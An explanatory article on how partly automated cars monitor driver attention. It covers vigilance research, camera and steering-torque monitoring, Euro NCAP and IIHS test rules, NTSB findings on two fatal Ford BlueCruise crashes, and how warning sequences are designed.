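# Making drivers supervise automated cars: attention monitoring, warnings, penalties and their cost in usefulness

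## Why partly automated cars need a supervisor, and why people supervise poorly

A partly automated car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and takes over when the automation fails. Most automated cars on sale work this way. Their safety depends on the person paying attention, so carmakers and governments have come up with ways to keep drivers attentive: cameras aimed at the face, chimes, vibrating seats, automation that switches off, design rules for manufacturers, and fines. Whether these can work depends on what the driver has to do and why people find it hard.

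### What the car does and what it leaves to the driver

Partial automation usually combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed the driver has chosen and keeps a gap to the vehicle in front, with lane centring, which follows the painted lines. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, by the safety engineer Phil Koopman, explains that a car has partial automation if it can do both at once, following a bend while adjusting its speed to the traffic ahead. The driver must still spot hazards and failures of the automation, and act on both. The system is not required to warn the driver of a problem.

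The name "Level 2" comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here because the human's duty changes at each step.

| | Level 2: partial automation | Level 3: conditional automation | Level 4: high automation |
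|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers and controls speed | The system | The system | The system |
| Who watches the road | The driver | The system | The system |
| Who steps in when the system reaches its limits | The driver, with or without a warning | The human, when the system issues a request | The system |

According to SAE International's (2021) plain-language chart accompanying the standard, a Level 2 driver "must constantly supervise", while the person in a Level 3 car must drive when the feature requests it. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes a Level 3-type system that keeps a car in its lane on motorways at up to 60 km/h. The person inside doesn't have to monitor the road, but has ten seconds to take over after a request. A Level 2 driver may have to take over without any request.

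These levels describe the role that a manufacturer intends for the human, regardless of what the human actually does, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver under the standard. A higher level does not necessarily mean a more capable car. Canellas and Haga (2020) note in *Unsafe At Any Level* that levels are "assigned, rather than measured" under the standard. A car that handles junctions and traffic lights can therefore stay at Level 2 as long as its maker holds a human responsible for safety.

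Suppose a driver is following another car on a motorway at 70 mph with partial automation on. The car in front swerves into the next lane and reveals a stationary vehicle 120 metres ahead. At 70 mph, the driver's car would reach it in a little under four seconds. The driver might well expect the cruise control to brake, since it has been braking for slower traffic all evening.

Some partly automated cars will not brake for a stopped vehicle at high speed. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, reports that Ford designed the cruise control of its 2022 Mustang Mach-E to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, even when the sensors detect them. "Stationary" means that the sensors have never registered the vehicle as moving, so the rule does not cover a car that they have tracked as it slowed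 to a halt. Ford chose this design because the sensors more easily mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car at long range, and braking hard for nothing endangers the traffic behind. But the owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph limit. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, may not help either. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect current camera-and-radar systems to identify a stopped vehicle with enough certainty to brake for it at high speed in the dark. Two Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles in early 2024, killing three people.

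The human supervisor is needed for practical as well as legal reasons. Engineers deliberately left a weakness in the system because fixing it would have created another, and the driver has to compensate for it.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War. As their watch went on, British radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more of the blips that marked German submarines, even though they were well trained and had every reason to care. The US National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that the Royal Air Force asked for an investigation. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then studied the problem in the laboratory.

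Mackworth's clock test was a very monotonous task. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face, one step every second, and reported when it skipped a step, which happened twelve times in 20 minutes. Some watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions separated by a half-hour break, according to Shalev in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour and continued to fall more slowly for the rest of the two hours. The people who took a break recovered completely. Later experiments confirmed this vigilance decline in many other tasks, and according to the National Academies, at least half of the eventual loss occurs within the first 15 minutes.

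Mackworth also looked for ways to stop the decline. In one version of the experiment, participants watched a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this made no difference. In another version, they received a single telephone message after an hour encouraging them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, attributes the benefit to the interruption. It reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. But the call both interrupted participants and encouraged them, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. Still, telling participants beforehand to be alert achieved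 little, and an owner's manual does much the same when it tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road.

Researchers still disagree about what exactly goes wrong in the observer. They usually analyse the problem with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between people's ability to tell a signal from background and their willingness to report one. The measure of ability, d′, is the distance between the average evidence with and without a signal, divided by the standard deviation. Willingness depends on a criterion, the strength of evidence that a person demands before responding. People miss more signals if d′ falls or the criterion rises. But *The vigilance decrement* also takes seriously a simpler possibility, that people stop attending for stretches of time because they look away or daydream. During such a stretch they make neither correct reports nor false alarms, which in the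 data is hard to distinguish from a drop in d′ combined with a stricter criterion. In a car, a camera can catch a driver who looks away much more easily than one who daydreams.

A stopped lorry on a motorway is much more conspicuous than a skipped step of Mackworth's clock pointer, and people detect conspicuous, lasting signals better. But the driver's signals are far rarer, and detection gets worse as signals become rarer. Mackworth's participants had 36 skips an hour to find. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) cites an analysis of one advanced car on real roads in which the driver had to act only once every 150 to 250 miles, or once every two to four hours at 65 mph.

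Direct tests have mostly found the expected decline in drivers' vigilance over time. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), by Eric Greenlee and colleagues, used a driving simulator to test whether watching for hazards during automated driving produces this decline. Rice Magazine's *Attention Drivers*, an account of Greenlee's research with the psychologist Pat DeLucia, gives a success rate of 88 percent at best, even in the first ten minutes. In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), Greenlee said that drivers were not staying alert and that the problem got worse over time.

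McWilliams and Ward attribute the decline to underload. People perform poorly when a task demands too much, but also when it demands too little, because keeping their attention on an undemanding task uses up mental resources too. They call the result passive fatigue. Drivers report a lower workload, less engagement and more wandering thoughts after automated driving than after manual driving. However, 18 of the 20 papers in their review relied on simulators, where a crash cannot injure the driver, so studies on real roads are needed to show how monitored drivers behave there.

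### Trusting a machine that usually works

Boredom is one reason people supervise poorly. Another is automation complacency, in which people learn to stop checking a machine because it keeps working.

The classic demonstration is an aviation study, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), in which 40 people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on track and managed its fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored its systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high; for others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the participants whose routine had constant reliability were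 substantially worse at detecting the malfunctions it missed than those whose routine varied in reliability.

In a less often quoted result from the same experiment, participants monitored the automation very efficiently when that was their only task, and its reliability made no difference. Complacency therefore seems to depend a lot on how people divide their attention when they have something else to do. Drivers using partial automation are supposed to have nothing else to do, but they find something, and McWilliams and Ward note that they are more likely to pick up a smartphone when the automation is on.

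Koopman illustrates the problem with stop signs. If a car stopped at only half of them, its driver would be ready to brake at every one or would turn the feature off. After a car has stopped at 999 in a row, hardly any driver will be ready to brake at the thousandth. So improving the automation makes the driver a worse supervisor, up to the point where the car doesn't need one. The better car isn't more dangerous overall, because it also fails less often, but its driver is less likely to expect each remaining failure.

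Canellas and Haga judge Level 2 more harshly, as a case of "leftover allocation", in which engineers automate whatever they can and assume that the human will manage the rest. They compare the driver to someone on a two-person team whose teammate has the only instructions, who must finish the job without notice if the teammate can't, and who takes all the blame for any failure. They argue that nearly 70 years of research made the resulting accidents foreseeable. That research is strong evidence against a car that merely tells its driver to pay attention, but weaker evidence against one that actively helps the driver do so. Canellas and Haga themselves object to relying on human supervision "without express consideration" of what the human can do.

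### Coming back takes longer than looking back

An inattentive driver could still be safe if recovery were quick, and some parts of it are. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) summarises an earlier simulator study in which drivers asked to take over looked away from what they were doing within about half a second and had their hands on the wheel after a second and a half.

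Understanding the traffic takes much longer. Lu and colleagues showed 34 people 24 animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a view from above and marked whether each was going faster or slower than their own. They placed the cars more accurately as viewing time increased, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, when the improvement levelled off. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 200 metres in 7 seconds and about 375 in 12.

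A driver can brake for an obstacle directly ahead without knowing where all the surrounding traffic is, so these figures overstate the time needed for the simplest emergencies. They fit better when the driver has to change lanes or work out what the danger is. In another simulator study that Lu and colleagues describe, drivers needed at least 8 seconds of warning to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as drivers who had been in control all along.

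People can respond poorly even to a long warning. When the Department for Transport had 97 people take over from a simulated self-driving car, some needed more than ten seconds, and few checked their mirrors. Nobody had told them about the ten-second limit, which may have slowed some of them down, but they all got a beep and a visual alert. The driver in the motorway example has under four seconds and perhaps no alert, so that driver needs to be paying attention already.

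### Drifting off and picking up the phone

Inattention comes in two kinds that call for different remedies. In mind-wandering, the driver's thoughts drift from the road unintentionally, often while their eyes still point forwards. In misuse, the driver knowingly does something the system does not allow for, commonly texting. Koopman lists more determined forms of misuse: hanging an object on the steering wheel so that the sensor registers a hand, holding a phone above the wheel so that the camera registers eyes on the road, and using the automation to get home drunk.

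Penalties, such as a fine or the loss of the automation for the rest of the journey, can deter drivers from texting because texting is a choice. They are of little use against mind-wandering, which drivers don't choose and usually don't notice until something interrupts it. Mackworth's briefing was of little use for the same reason. Interruptions, breaks and some real involvement in the driving are more likely to help. Penalties can still influence earlier decisions, such as whether to switch on the automation when tired.

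Unintended lapses of attention and deliberate distraction are not always easy to separate. Complacency contributes to both, since a driver who trusts the car daydreams more easily and also sees less harm in a quick look at a message. A glance at the navigation map can also start innocently and last far too long. Even so, an enforcement system built for only one kind of inattention will miss much of the other.

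Measures to keep drivers attentive fall into five groups. Sensors in the car can measure attention by monitoring the driver's hands or eyes. Warnings by light, sound or touch can bring it back. If the driver does not respond, the car can withdraw the automation. Regulators can require manufacturers to install these systems and make them work. Police and courts can punish inattentive drivers, much as they do for speeding or drink-driving.

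## How the car judges whether the driver is paying attention

A car's software has to infer whether the driver is attentive, because no sensor measures attention directly. It relies on measurements such as how hard a hand turns the steering wheel, which way the face points and how far the eyelids are open. The inference can be wrong because a sensor misreads the driver, for instance by placing their gaze on the road when it is on a phone, or because the software applies a bad rule to correct readings. Both problems occurred in the two fatal Ford crashes of early 2024.

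When a person drives manually, the car's movement is useful evidence of attention, because a tired or distracted driver drifts in the lane and holds speed less steadily. Partial automation removes much of this evidence. *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck, 2021) points out that speed gives no information about the driver while adaptive cruise control is regulating it. According to the NTSB, a Ford feature that checks for drowsiness by measuring variability in steering works only while the driver is steering manually. Engineers can also measure heart rate, brain activity or the skin's electrical conductance. However, *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023) describes sensors attached to the body as expensive and intrusive, and the signals vary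 from person to person. The remaining sources of evidence are the driver's hands and face.

### Hands on the wheel

A car with steering-torque sensing judges attention by measuring how much the driver's hands twist the wheel. A timer runs while the sensor detects no twist. In the hands-required mode of BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, the first warning appears after 15 seconds without steering input, in which time a car at 70 mph covers about 470 metres.

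A system that measures steering torque can warn a driver who has both hands on the wheel but isn't turning it, as on a straight road. Some carmakers avoid this by fitting the rim with a sensor that detects the touch of a hand electrically, without requiring any force. But neither touch nor torque shows where the driver is looking. A driver can rest one hand on the wheel and scroll through messages with the other. In a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, that the NTSB investigated, the driver was playing a game on his phone with partial automation on. The agency has long treated reliance on steering torque as a basic weakness of these systems.

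Keeping hands on the wheel still has some value, because a driver who is already holding it can steer sooner. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, grades partial automation using its *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), which awards up to 5 points for monitoring the hands and up to 20 for detecting distraction. Hands-free systems barely monitor the hands at all. BlueCruise, for example, requires some force on the wheel when the driver switches on its hands-free mode, and then relies on a camera.

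### A camera on the face

The camera usually works in infrared, which gives a clearer picture when daylight falls on only part of the face. Software first finds the head in the image and works out which way it points. In the system that Gerling Konrad and colleagues built in Sydney, one neural network finds the head and a second model locates landmarks on the face. An algorithm then compares four of these landmarks, the outer corners of the eyes and the two corners of the jaw, with a template of a face. If X is a landmark's position on the template and x is its position in the image, the algorithm looks for a rotation R and a shift t such that a point at RX + t would appear at x in the image, for all four landmarks at once. R gives the orientation of the head, but the researchers used only its left-right angle.

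Drivers do not always look where their heads are pointing. Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the driver turns the head towards something, from "lizard" movements, in which the head stays still and the eyes move. A system that tracks only the head will miss a lizard movement, such as a glance down at the instruments. To compensate for not tracking eye movements, the Sydney system treated anything close to the direction of the face as visible to the driver, and gave half weight to objects towards the edge of that region.

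Cars with eye tracking estimate the line of sight from the eyes themselves. They use the same image to measure eyelid opening, which Euro NCAP defines as the distance between the upper and lower lids at the middle of the eye. They distinguish a blink from sleep by how long the lids stay shut.

Even perfect eye tracking can't establish whether the driver has looked at the things that matter. Gerling Konrad and colleagues tried to find out by comparing the direction of the driver's head with the pedestrians and vehicles that the car's sensors had detected. Seven people took turns supervising the car over 25 laps of an urban route, and the software sorted their behaviour at a busy junction into 15 cases of regular attention and 10 of low attention. The software grouped similar cases together, so "low" means lower than on the other laps, not necessarily dangerous. The experiment is a limited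 test of drivers, but it shows how carmakers could check more than whether the driver is facing forwards.

### Sunglasses, darkness and different faces

The Sydney system sometimes lost track of the driver's head when it turned too far, when the lighting was poor or when something covered part of the face. The researchers filtered out readings that differed sharply from the rest. Filtering removes errors, but discarding too many readings leaves periods with no measurement of where the driver is looking.

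Sunglasses may not block monitoring, because lenses that look dark to a person can still let infrared through. Euro NCAP therefore classifies them by how much light they pass at the camera's wavelength. Monitoring must keep working if the lenses pass more than 70 percent. If they pass less than 15 percent, it is allowed to stop, but the car must inform the driver within ten seconds. The protocol sets no requirement for lenses in between.

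When very dark glasses hide the driver's eyes, the camera may still be able to track the head. Euro NCAP classes such a system as degraded because it can detect owl movements, where the driver turns their head, but not lizard movements, where only the eyes move. The system would therefore miss a driver looking at the central screen without turning their head.

The protocol also requires monitoring to work from night-time light of 1 lux to daylight of 100,000 lux, for drivers aged 16 to 80, and for all six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale used by dermatologists. It must still work if the driver has a beard or wears a face mask. It is allowed to fail if the driver has a hat, a long fringe, thick eyelash make-up or a hand at the top of the wheel, provided the car informs the driver.

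The monitoring system must work for drivers whose eyelids open anywhere from 6 to 12 millimetres. A 6-millimetre opening may mean that one driver's eyes are fully open and another's are half shut. Software that compares everyone with one fixed value will either raise false alarms about people with narrow eyes or miss drowsiness in people with wide ones, so it needs to learn what each driver's eyes look like when awake.

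These are all requirements for manufacturers and don't measure how well cars perform. Manufacturers supply most of the evidence themselves in a dossier, and Euro NCAP suggests only a small amount. Its *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) gives indicative figures of two test subjects for each of three bands of skin tone, and one for each of three bands of eyelid opening. With one person in a band, testers can't tell whether a system has trouble with narrow eyes in general or only with that person's face. Manufacturers may test more people. Euro NCAP's laboratories also make spot checks in which the test driver wears a randomly chosen cap, brimless hat, face mask or pair of dark sunglasses, according to the *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026).

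### From a gaze to a verdict

Once the software has determined the driver's line of sight, it assigns the gaze to a zone. Ford's zones include the windscreen, the infotainment screen in the centre of the dashboard, the instrument cluster, the front side windows and the footwells. Only looking at the windscreen counts as paying attention. A timer starts when the driver looks away from it and resets when the driver looks back. The 2022 Mustang Mach-E classed the driver as distracted after five seconds of continuous looking away, then began a series of increasingly urgent warnings.

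Such a timer has two settings: how long the driver may look away, and how long they must look back to reset it. Ford set the second to 0.2 seconds.

Euro NCAP adds a running total to detect drivers who repeatedly look away briefly. The July 2026 protocol defines six states.

| State | What counts |
|---|---|
| Long distraction | One continuous look away from the road, with a limit of 3 to 4 seconds |
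| Accumulated short glances | Looks away from the road that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period |
| Phone use | Repeated looks at a mobile phone, as a special case of accumulated short glances |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
| Sleep | Eyes closed continuously for 3 seconds or more |
| Unresponsive driver | No look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning, or eyes closed for 6 seconds or more |

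Manufacturers choose a limit for long distraction between 3 and 4 seconds, and they may use a different method for detecting accumulated glances if it works. Drivers must not be able to adjust the sensitivity. Euro NCAP also awards points for recognising drowsiness and the effects of alcohol or drugs. To recognise these, the software may take up to ten minutes of driving to learn how the driver behaves.

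The running total also needs a reset. In principle, it ends when the driver has looked at the road long enough to interpret the situation fully, and Euro NCAP has the manufacturer declare how long that is. The NTSB gives the requirement as two seconds, which is ten times Ford's figure but less than the 7 to 12 seconds that participants in the study by Lu and colleagues needed to place the surrounding cars accurately. A much longer reset would be hard to use, since good drivers regularly look away from the road ahead to check their mirrors.

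None of the six states covers a driver who gazes at the road and thinks about something else.

### San Antonio: many short looks at a screen

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The road was straight and lit, there was little traffic, and the Ford's driver had a clear view of the Honda from 1,300 feet (about 400 metres) away, which gave him about 12 seconds to react. A woman driving ahead of him changed lanes to avoid it. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or swerved, and the Honda's driver died. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped, but the Honda driver's blood alcohol was probably nearly four times the level at which Texas presumes intoxication.

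The Ford's driver told the police he had been following navigation directions to a charging station. The monitoring module recorded where he looked in the last five seconds.

| Where the driver looked | Duration (seconds) | Ford's timer at the end of the look | Total time off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
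| Road | 0.4 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Central screen | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Road | 0.2 | 0 | 4.0 |

The timer column counts from the start of the recording. The driver spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen, but the timer never came near its limit because every look ahead reset it. The system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. The camera seems to have read his gaze correctly, since the record matches his own account. The fault was in the rule, and a limit of three seconds would not have caught these glances either, as the longest lasted 1.6 seconds.

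The Ford driver's looks at the road were too short to help much. A driver can see that a car ahead is stationary mainly because its image grows. During the first look ahead in the record, the Ford closed from about 120 metres to 107, so the Honda's image grew by only about an eighth before the driver looked back at the screen. People can recognise a hazard in under half a second if they expect one. But Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), whose laboratory study the NTSB cites, found that when only 1 percent of scenes contained a hazard, participants given a brief view of each scene missed 57 percent of sudden, obvious hazards. On a nearly empty motorway, a driver has little reason to expect a parked car.

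Ford's timer did work earlier in the drive. Alerts sounded 29 and 8 seconds before the impact, each after the driver had looked away for at least five seconds and possibly eight. The exact time is uncertain because the alert sounds three seconds later if the driver is looking at the instrument cluster, and the data don't show whether he was. The driver must have looked at the road for the second alert to end, and the Honda was then in plain view less than 270 metres ahead. So he missed it even though the system had detected his distraction and alerted him.

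The NTSB adds the two long looks to the four seconds at the end and concludes that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well above Euro NCAP's limit of 10. This is probably too high for that exact period, because most of the look that set off the alert 29 seconds before the end must have happened before the period began. Only one second of that look, five of the next and four at the end certainly fall within the period, which makes at least ten seconds.

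Euro NCAP's rule adds up the time the driver has looked away from the road over the most recent 30 seconds. When the second alert sounded, that period included both of the driver's long looks away, which totaled at least ten seconds. If nothing had reset the total, it would have stayed at ten seconds or more until the impact. A car using this rule would then have continued to treat the driver as distracted during the final five seconds, when Ford's system classified him as attentive.

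But looking at the road for two seconds could have reset that total too, and nobody knows where the driver looked for most of the time between the two alerts, or for the three seconds after the second one. If he watched the road for two seconds between his two long looks away, his known time looking away would have totalled only nine seconds by the time of the crash, just under the limit. Euro NCAP's rule is clearly better than Ford's at recognising his behaviour, but the data can't show that it would have caught him. The NTSB asked Ford to make its new cars warn about accumulated glances away from the road.

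### Philadelphia: looking ahead, but at what?

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. Another Mach-E in hands-free mode was doing 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it, apparently to help. A car ahead of the Mach-E swerved around them. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, and the drivers of the Elantra and the Prius died.

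The Ford's monitoring system had issued an alert 26 seconds earlier. But for the last five seconds, it recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen and classified her as attentive with high confidence.

The NTSB tested how reliable this reading was. Investigators put a volunteer in the same model of car, matched the driver's position, and asked him to look at markers on the windscreen and dashboard, then at a phone held upright and sideways, in line with the road. The system detected that he was looking off the road when he looked at markers just below the windscreen. But whenever he looked at the phone, it recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The camera sits on the steering column and points at the driver's face, so it cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. It measures the direction of the driver's gaze but not the distance to what he is looking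 at.

So the system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in line with it, and its high confidence applied only to the direction of the driver's gaze. The NTSB attributes the driver's failure to respond to a combination of alcohol, disengagement from driving and excessive speed, so the monitoring was not the only problem. Ford did not design the camera system to detect impairment. The crash led to a criminal case.

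Carmakers can detect phone use by looking for the phone or for the way a driver holds it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US testing organisation, has its test drivers hold a phone-shaped object. Euro NCAP awards points for detecting phones on the driver's knee and in the lap, and more points for harder positions, such as at the upper left or right of the steering wheel or in front of the instruments. It also tests a phone held up against the left or right of the view through the windscreen, but its protocol excludes the central area, where a phone is most nearly in line with the road ahead.

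### Missed distraction and false alarms

Stricter limits catch more distracted drivers, but they also produce more false alarms. If a carmaker cuts its limit for a single look away from the road from five seconds to three, the car will catch a driver who reads a message for four seconds. It will also warn a driver who spends three and a half seconds looking for a gap in the next lane. A longer reset can cause false alarms too. If the driver has to watch the road for two unbroken seconds, and the camera loses track of their eyes halfway through, the total carries on as though they had never looked up. Ford's quick reset spared attentive drivers such false alarms, but it missed the glances in San Antonio.

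In signal detection theory, changing the limit moves the criterion, which reduces one type of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a carmaker needs a higher d′, which requires evidence that better separates attentive from distracted drivers. Better eye tracking can provide that evidence, as can a rule that uses the whole pattern of glances.

Euro NCAP suggests the following targets. It states that they are indicative and not pass marks, and they don't show what any car achieves.

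| State | False alerts | Share of real cases detected |
|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | One in 20 hours | 80 percent for most types of look |
| Accumulated short glances | One in 20 hours | 60 percent |
| Phone use | One in 20 hours | 60 percent |
| Microsleep | One in 100 hours | 40 percent |
| Sleep | One in 200 hours | 40 percent |
| Unresponsive driver | One in 1,000 hours | 60 percent |

The target for detecting sleeping drivers is only 40 percent, despite the danger they pose, probably because sleep at the wheel is rare. If a driver has one long distraction an hour, a system that meets the targets will produce 80 correct distraction alerts and 5 false ones in 100 hours, so about 94 percent are correct. If the same driver falls asleep once in 1,000 hours, the system will produce an average of 0.4 correct sleep alerts and 5 false ones in that time, so only about 7 percent are correct.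 With the false-alert rate of the distraction alarm, the share would be below 1 percent. A false sleep alarm may also be more disruptive, because the car may respond to sleep much more forcefully than to a long glance.

A low false alarm rate is hard to verify. The guidance suggests testing for 30 to 100 hours of ordinary driving by day and as many by night. At the minimum, 60 hours in total, a system with three times the target rate of false sleep alerts would still have about a 40 percent chance of producing none. Detection is easier to measure, but manufacturers measure it with people who look away on instruction. A real driver who leans over to find a dropped phone may be harder to classify.

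Engineers and drivers also differ on what counts as a false alarm. Euro NCAP counts an alert as false if it doesn't fit the manufacturer's definition of distraction. If the limit is three seconds, an alert after two is false, but one after three is correct even if the driver was looking at something relevant to the traffic. The driver may find both alerts equally annoying. Euro NCAP's laboratories therefore also drive each car on public roads and note irrelevant warnings, such as a distraction alert while the test driver is watching the road. Euro NCAP says it may withhold the points for driver monitoring if it finds serious problems with driver acceptance.

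Carmakers can soften the trade-off by having the car respond to inattention with something less intrusive than a warning. When drivers look at their mirrors or instruments, Euro NCAP gives points if the car makes its collision warning or automatic emergency braking react at least 0.2 seconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver, but no points for warning them that they have looked away. The car must make this change within one second of the driver looking away. That limit would be far too strict for a chime, but it works here because a driver who has only checked a mirror will normally not notice the change.

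## How the car recalls the driver's attention or withdraws the automation

When the software detects signs that a driver has stopped watching the road, the car normally gives a mild warning, which becomes harder to ignore the longer the driver takes to respond. If no warning works, many cars slow down or stop. Some then prevent the driver from switching the automation back on.

### From a message to the brakes

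If a driver using Ford's BlueCruise in a 2022 Mustang Mach-E looks at the central screen for five seconds, the car shows a message in the instrument cluster and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument cluster instead, the car shows only the message at first and adds the chime three seconds later. The sound then becomes continuous, and the car adds a vibration. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car brakes. According to the NTSB, it slows to 10 km/h if it detects the lane lines and there is no vehicle ahead, and stops if it can't detect the lines.

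The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) sets time limits for such sequences in its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024). Its test driver turns on the automation on a straight road in daylight, looks down at the centre of the steering wheel and picks up a foam block the size of a phone. The driver then ignores everything the car does for up to 35 seconds while a passenger watches the road. The testers do this three times and count the worst result. To earn the top mark for reminders, the car must give two kinds of alert at once, such as a message and a chime, within 10 seconds, and add a third kind or start slowing down within 20 seconds. A separate mark for emergency procedures depends partly on whether the car starts slowing down within 35 seconds.

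Euro NCAP offers points for a faster response. To earn them, the car must warn the driver as soon as it detects a long distraction, after three or four seconds, with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. It may class the driver as unresponsive three seconds later. It then gives a distinct warning and must begin an emergency manoeuvre within five seconds.

| Response | Ford's 2022 Mach-E | IIHS limit for the top mark | Euro NCAP |
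|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of alert at once | 5 seconds, or 8 if the driver is looking at the instruments | 10 seconds | 3 to 4 seconds |
| A third kind of alert | Within 20 seconds, judging by its IIHS mark | 20 seconds, unless the car is already slowing | Not required |
| Automatic slowing | After the vibration | 35 seconds | About 11 to 12 seconds |

All times start when the driver looks away. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 700 metres in the time between the two organisations' limits for automatic slowing.

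All of these warnings would come too late for the driver in the motorway example. They are meant to cut long looks short, so that fewer hazards appear while the driver is looking away. The timing of the first alert therefore matters more than how forceful the last one is. The NTSB asked Ford to time its first and later alerts to minimize how long drivers look away from the road.

Earlier alerts also annoy more people. To limit this, Euro NCAP lets manufacturers suppress distraction warnings for the rest of a journey once the driver has acknowledged the first one, provided the car also responds to distraction in another way, such as by making its emergency braking more sensitive. This seems reasonable for someone driving by hand, but it is harder to defend in a partly automated car, where the driver has to notice hazards that the emergency braking may miss.

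### Calculating which warning to use

Carmakers usually fix the order of the warnings in advance. Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021), in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, proposed that engineers calculate the order instead. They designed their method for conditional automation and hoped to extend it to partial automation.

The model describes each situation by how attentive the driver is, which alerts are on and how fast the car is going. Each combination of alerts has a nuisance value, and each speed has a value for progress with the journey. Risk depends on both speed and attentiveness. A controller specifies which alerts and speed to use in every situation where the driver is not fully attentive. With three levels of attentiveness, two alerts and two speeds, there are 16 such situations and eight possible settings for each, which makes 8¹⁶,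 or about 280 trillion, possible controllers. A search algorithm looks for those that no other controller can beat on nuisance, progress or risk without doing worse on one of the other two.

The calculation yields a range of good compromises, so somebody still has to decide how much annoyance to accept for a given reduction in risk. It also requires an estimate of how quickly drivers respond. The model assumes that the chance of a change in the driver's attentiveness within *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which such changes happen under a particular set of alerts and at a particular speed. If a chime restores attention after five seconds on average, for example, λ is 0.2 per second, and the driver has a 45 percent chance of responding within three seconds and an 86 percent chance within ten.

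Under this formula, a driver who has ignored the chime for ten seconds is exactly as likely to respond in the next second as one who has only just heard it. That is hard to believe of someone who is asleep or ill, and a long silence is itself a reason to try something else. In the proposed controller, a timer triggers a check on whether to change the alerts or lower the speed whenever the driver has not recovered. But Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are much harder to determine than the rest of the model. Without good measurements of how drivers in different states respond to each alert, the optimum is based on guesses.

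### Warnings that the driver can feel

A message works only if the driver sees it, and music or conversation can drown out a chime. A haptic alert avoids both problems. The IIHS accepts several kinds as reminders, including vibration, seat belt tugs and brake pulses. It also counts the cruise control easing off so that the car coasts.

Small motors can warn the driver by shaking the seat cushion or the rim of the steering wheel. A vibrating wheel suits hands-free driving poorly, because a driver whose hands are off the wheel can't feel it. The seat always touches the driver, although a rough road or a thick coat can mask a weak vibration. A belt tug tightens the strap across the chest, which is harder to mistake for the road surface. A brake pulse briefly applies the brakes to jolt the driver's whole body. It also disturbs passengers and affects the traffic behind, so it makes more sense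 late in the warning sequence than as a response to every long glance away from the road. Ford likewise delays its vibration until the driver has ignored a message and a chime.

Neither rating programme gives much advantage to haptic alerts, such as a tug on the seat belt. Euro NCAP lets manufacturers choose between sound and vibration to accompany a visual warning, and the IIHS accepts any two kinds of alert at the first stage.

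The IIHS test also can't show which alert is best at waking people, because its driver is awake and ignores the alerts on purpose, and the testers time the car's alerts, not the driver's reactions. Even reaction times would be of little use for predicting how sleeping drivers respond if they were measured in alert participants. An alert person only has to notice the signal and look up, while a sleeping person has to wake, work out what is happening and then steer, and people are often slow and confused just after waking. An experiment would need participants who are really asleep, in a simulator or on a closed track. It would have to measure how well they drive afterwards as well as how quickly they wake, because a violent jolt might wake someone very quickly but make them wrench the wheel.

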